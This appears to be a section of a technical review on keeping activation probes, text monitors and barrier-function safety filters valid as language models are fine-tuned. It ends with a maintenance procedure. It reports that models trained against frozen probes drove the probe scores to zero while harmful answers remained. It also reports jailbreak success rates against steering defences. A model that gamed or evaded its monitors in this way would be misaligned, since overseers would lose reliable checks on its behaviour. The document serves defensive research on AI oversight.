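A probe goes out of date because training can change the activations it reads. Developers can refit the probe after every update, give it inputs that change less, or monitor text instead of activations.

### Refitting after every update

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested refitting in a difficult case, where the probes also supplied the training signal. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which both comply with harmful requests, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which often lies under pressure. At each training step, the model answered a batch of prompts, a probe scored every token of the answers, and the update pushed those scores towards harmless or honest. A penalty kept the model close to its original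 behaviour on ordinary requests.

They compared three ways of treating the probe:

- A *frozen* probe kept its original weights throughout.
- A *continuously updated* probe had some further training after every model update, starting from its current weights.
- A *retrained* probe was a new one, fitted from scratch after every model update.

To refit a harmfulness probe, researchers ran the same 1,500 labelled answers through the changed model and recorded the new activations. This required computation but no new labels.

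With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but a separate automatic judge still rated the answers' harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had both shifted along the probe's direction until they were on the harmless side of the threshold, although the two groups were still easy to tell apart. This is an extreme case of the threshold drift that Shire and Kim measured.

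The refitted probes turned by up to about 90° during training, and harmfulness fell substantially. On a test of honesty under pressure, the Qwen model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe design.

After training, the researchers fitted a new linear probe to each model to see whether harmfulness was still detectable. The table shows the AUROC of these new probes for models trained against a single linear probe.

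| Probe used during training | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.88 | 0.90 |

After the model was trained against a group of 16 non-linear probes, a linear probe could detect slightly less, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.87. For dishonesty, new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Refitting the probes mattered more than how it was done. Retraining from scratch worked about as well as continuing from the old weights, although some later layers became harder to read.

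These runs were short, with 50 updates to a small adapter for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. The researchers report AUROC for the best layer, and an AUROC near 0.88 leaves many errors at a low false-alarm rate. So the experiment suggests that refitting can recover the ranking of prompts, but developers would still have to choose a new threshold after each refit.

### Why a training signal needs a separate check

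In the frozen-probe runs, training optimised the probe's scores, so they were good even though the harmful behaviour remained. The researchers detected this failure only because they also used a judge that played no part in training.

Continuously refitting a probe makes it a better training signal but not an independent check. The researchers used 100 prompts from one benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep, then tested that version on 40 prompts from another. They also tested their newly fitted probes on data unrelated to the training and evaluation sets, where the harmfulness probes had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99.

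A separate check should also measure more than the property developers are training. The models with continuously updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They more often changed the subject, gave answers with no usable content, or produced broken text. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Broken text would count as a success on a harmfulness score alone.

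A reserved probe becomes less reliable as a check when developers repeatedly act on its results. If they adjust training until the probe passes the model, they have selected for the probe's mistakes. Similarly, using the test sample to enlarge a certified parameter region invalidates the guarantee. Developers need some labelled examples that influence neither the training nor the choice between versions.

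### Making a probe portable

Developers could avoid some refitting if the probe's inputs meant the same thing in every version of the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes one way to do this:

1. Choose a fixed set of example texts, called *anchors*. The experiments used 300 or 600.
2. Run the anchors through the model and store their activations.
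3. For each new text, measure the angle between its activations and those of every anchor.
4. Give the probe this list of angles instead of the activations.

Suppose a prompt's activations are 40° from an anchor's, and an update rotates all activations by 30°. If developers run the anchor through the updated model, the angle is still 40°. The list of angles to the anchors has the same length for every model, so developers can apply a probe from one model to another with a different number of layers.

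Bakker and Louizos tested this on two Qwen models that they fine-tuned on 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. They froze probes that distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that sounded dangerous. The table shows how far the probes' AUROC fell across four kinds of update.

| Probe | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
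| Anchored, one layer at a time | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Anchored, six layers combined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |
| Anchored, six layers combined, anchors run again after the update | 0.032–0.065 | 0.002–0.015 |

The anchored probes that combined six layers degraded much less than ordinary probes. But running the anchors through the updated model did not reliably help, and on the smaller model it sometimes made the degradation worse. The rotation argument therefore can't be the main explanation for why the method works.

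Combining layers may matter more than using anchors. On the larger model, anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary ones. If an update badly disturbs one layer, a probe that reads six can still use the other five. But the comparison included no ordinary probe that read all six layers, so it can't separate the effect of combining layers from the effect of using anchors.

Moving a probe to an entirely different model is harder. In tests on one set of unsafe answers, anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.95 on the model they were trained on and 0.86 on other models from the same pool. On three newer models from outside the pool, AUROC was 0.79, 0.63 and 0.58, though those models gave so few unsafe answers that the estimates are imprecise.

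A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem failed more clearly when it was transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It scored about 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe fitted to that model reached 0.79, so the model did contain the information that the transferred probe failed to detect.

AUROC also understates the loss at low false-alarm rates. In one test, Bakker and Louizos transferred probes that predicted how a model would judge the safety of its own answer. AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.890, while the detection rate at 10% false alarms fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. To get even that result, developers would have to find the right threshold for the new model. A portable probe can therefore save them from labelling a new training set, but they still need labelled examples to test it.

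### Probes carried through pretraining

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could stay accurate through part of pretraining. Their probes predict whether a model will solve a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, rather than detect harmful requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety monitors.

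Researchers compared two probe designs on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A *submodel probe* is a small separate network that reads the activations of every layer. A *LoRA probe* adapts the language model's own weights. They trained both probes after 200,000 steps of pretraining and tested them on later versions of the model.

| Probe | AUROC at 200,000 steps | AUROC at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
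| Submodel | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| LoRA | 0.674 | 0.568 |

The LoRA probe lost more, which makes sense because its changes were fitted to weights that pretraining then replaced. The submodel probe also kept most of its performance on another model, Apertus 8B, where its AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.743 between 400,000 and 2,627,000 steps.

Part of this stability may come from the questions. A hard problem tends to stay hard throughout pretraining, so a probe that recognised difficult questions would keep ranking them well even if it learned little about the changing model. One of the paper's tests is consistent with this. When Liu, Lun and colleagues damaged the OLMo model by adding random noise to its weights, its average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe predicted a fall from 0.516 to only 0.456, less than a third of the real one, while its AUROC stayed at about 0.76. A safety monitor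 that made the equivalent error would keep ranking prompts correctly but miss most of an increase in the model's overall rate of harmful answers.

### Monitors that read text

A monitor that reads only text doesn't depend on the model's internal geometry. Duan notes that such monitors are easier to reuse across models but can't detect what happens inside the model before it answers.

A monitor that reads only the user's prompt keeps the same error rates after a model update, as long as users keep sending the same kinds of prompt. But the updated model may be able to help with dangerous requests it couldn't answer before, so developers may need to change what the monitor looks for.

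A monitor that reads the model's answers is less secure. Suppose it finds 90% of leaks of personal information in ordinary paragraphs but only 50% of those in tables. If 10% of leaks are in tables, the monitor finds 86% overall. If fine-tuning makes the model use tables more often, so that half of the leaks are in tables, the monitor finds only 70%, even though its detection rate for each format hasn't changed.

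After training, the probe-trained models' answers included fajita recipes and broken text. A text monitor fitted to explicit refusals and ordinary harmful answers would have been fitted to few examples like these. But the researchers didn't measure a text monitor before and after training, so it is unknown how much its accuracy would have changed. Developers should test text monitors after an update too, using answers from the updated model.

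### What carries over from control theory

Control engineers know which updates can break a barrier certificate because each condition names what it depends on. Developers can make a similar list for a monitor:

| What changes | Activation probe | Monitor of users' prompts | Monitor of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Its inputs change. | Its inputs stay the same. | The kinds of answer can change. |
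| The formatting around each prompt | Its inputs change. | Its inputs change if it also reads the formatting. | The kinds of answer can change. |
| The requests that users send | Its error rates can change. | Its error rates can change. | Its error rates can change. |
| The definition of harm | Its labels may be wrong. | Its labels may be wrong. | Its labels may be wrong. |

A change in any of these is a reason to recheck the affected monitor. It may still work, just as a machine may still be safe when its certificate is invalid.

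Control theory also supports keeping the checker separate from the learner. A safety filter works with any new policy because it checks each proposed action regardless of what produced it. A text monitor has some of this independence, but an activation probe has less because its inputs are the internal activations of the network being trained.

A proof of safety for all future time doesn't carry over, because it needs three things that language models lack:

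- **A state.** The present state and action must be enough to determine the next state. The activations at one layer aren't enough, because the next token also depends on the rest of the conversation. The full text would be closer, but there are far too many possible texts to check.
- **Dynamics.** Developers know exactly how the network computes its next token. They have no equation for what a user will type next or what a web page will contain.
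- **An unsafe set.** People disagree about which texts are harmful, and the same instructions may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another.

Researchers can fill these gaps with learned substitutes, but a proof then concerns the substitutes.

### Barrier functions on language models

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest experimental results. It treats the activations at one layer as the state and the change in activations from one token to the next as the action. Its barrier function is a small neural network trained on activations from safe and unsafe answers. When the activations cross into the region this network classifies as unsafe, the method replaces the latest change with the nearest one that meets the barrier condition.

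For example, suppose the state is a single number x and the barrier function is B(x) = x − 1, so states up to 1 count as safe. The model moves x from 0.9 to 1.1, where B is 0.1. With a steering strength of α, the change in x from 0.9 must be at most −0.1α. The filter sends x to 0.899 if α = 0.01, the setting in the main experiments, or to 0.8 if α = 1.

Tran and colleagues measured how often attacks on four models produced harmful answers. The barriers were trained on nine of the attack methods, but the test used those methods with different harmful requests. A tenth method, which adapted to the defence, appeared only in the test.

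| Model | Nine known methods, before and after | Adaptive method, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% to 0.0% | 70% to 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% to 0.8% | 74% to 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% to 1.3% | 72% to 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% to 0.7% | 62% to 25% |

Steering did little harm on most measures, but Qwen2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 25% to 13%. Stronger steering also made the model refuse more harmless prompts, as a conservative safety filter does. With α = 1, the adaptive method succeeded against Qwen2 only 3% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 28% without steering.

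Tran and colleagues prove that their correction meets the barrier condition under a local approximation in which the filter sets the activations directly. They say the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended meaning of safety, and covers activations, not the resulting text. The training loss only teaches the barriers to separate safe examples from unsafe ones, the weakness Jin and colleagues identified in some barrier functions for robots.

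Tran and colleagues trained and tested each barrier on the same version of a model, so their results don't show whether a barrier stays valid after fine-tuning. Barriers read the same kind of activations as probes, and the evidence on probes suggests that a barrier often wouldn't stay valid. An outdated barrier could also do more damage than an outdated alarm, because if harmless activations shifted into the region it classifies as unsafe, the filter would start changing harmless answers.

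Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, offer more of a proof, but for an idealised model that treats the layers of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, as continuous time. A filter adjusts the first token's activations to control a toxicity score that depends on the last token's activations. They prove that the filter always keeps this score below the toxicity threshold by at least a chosen margin.

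This margin can absorb small changes to the toxicity classifier. If a new classifier's scores differ from the old one's by at most 0.02 and the filter enforces a margin of 0.05, at least 0.03 remains. Fine-tuning the language model, however, calls for a new check. The proof requires the first token to have enough influence over the last one throughout the region where the filter operates, and Singh and colleagues say this must be verified at the deployed weights. They also say their guarantees don't describe the behaviour of a deployed language model, which uses discrete layers and samples its words at random.

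*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies reachability to activations to predict unsafe text before the model writes it. The monitor can stop the answer, call a human, or steer the model towards a safer continuation.

The analogy with control theory is closer when a language model acts in a limited environment. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built guardrails for simulated driving and online shopping, where the outcomes to avoid included collisions and bankruptcy. These are much easier to define than harmful text. Their guardrail replaces risky actions with safe ones, and they describe it as suitable for any model, which should include a fine-tuned version of the original. But they train the guardrail by reinforcement learning, so the evidence that it works is experimental, and it could still fail if fine-tuning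 led the model into situations the guardrail had not encountered.

### A maintenance procedure

Developers can combine these findings into a routine for each update. The studies supporting its main steps updated models with at most 14 billion parameters. None of them tested the whole routine, or any of its steps on a frontier model.

1. **List what the monitor depends on.** The list should include the weights, prompt format, layers, token positions, threshold and expected traffic. Duan recommends a new check after any fine-tuning and a quick spot check after quantization. Even the spot check should include false alarms.

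2. **Store what the check will need.** Developers should keep the old model, or its activations on a fixed set of prompts, because realignment requires them. They should also keep the probe's labelled training examples, a sample of harmless prompts for setting the threshold, and separate harmless and harmful examples for the final test. Before the update, they should write down the lowest detection rate and highest false-alarm rate they will accept.

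3. **Decide what to check first.** With many monitors, developers can use Duan's prediction method to find the ones most likely to have failed. Duan intends it for setting priorities and not for certifying a monitor. Monitors that read answers may deserve priority. In a small test of 12 combinations, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

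4. **Measure the frozen monitor on the updated model.** Developers need the false-alarm and detection rates at the old threshold, as well as AUROC, because Shire and Kim found large threshold errors where AUROC had hardly changed. The number of harmful examples limits what this test can show. If the monitor detects 80% of 100 harmful examples, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 400 examples it is about 4.

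5. **Re-set the threshold if the ranking is still good.** Suppose the requirements are at most 1% false alarms and at least 70% detection. After an update, the old threshold gives 6% and 85%. A new threshold brings false alarms back to 1% and detection to 72%, so the monitor can stay in use once a separate sample confirms both figures.

6. **Realign or refit if it isn't.** If detection had fallen to 55% at the new threshold, a further change of threshold could only raise it by allowing more false alarms. Developers can try Duan's realignment first, because it needs no labels. Refitting can reuse old labelled texts, as in the probe-training experiments. Developers should add newly labelled answers from the updated model if its style has changed. After either repair, they have to set the threshold again and repeat the final test.

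7. **Withhold the model if the monitor still fails.** Developers can keep the previous version in service, which is the closest equivalent to switching to a verified backup controller. They should do the same if they have too few labelled examples to tell whether the monitor works, or if a separate check of the model's answers finds harm that the monitor misses. No experiment has established where these limits should be. A text monitor can provide extra protection in the meantime, but only if developers have tested it on the new model's answers.

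8. **Replace test examples that have influenced a decision.** If developers refit a probe ten times and keep the version with the best test result, that result is probably too optimistic. They need fresh examples for the final measurement. For frequent updates, they also need to divide the allowed risk of a wrong approval between them, as with any long series of statistical checks. How many new labels this would take for a frontier model in continual training is unknown.
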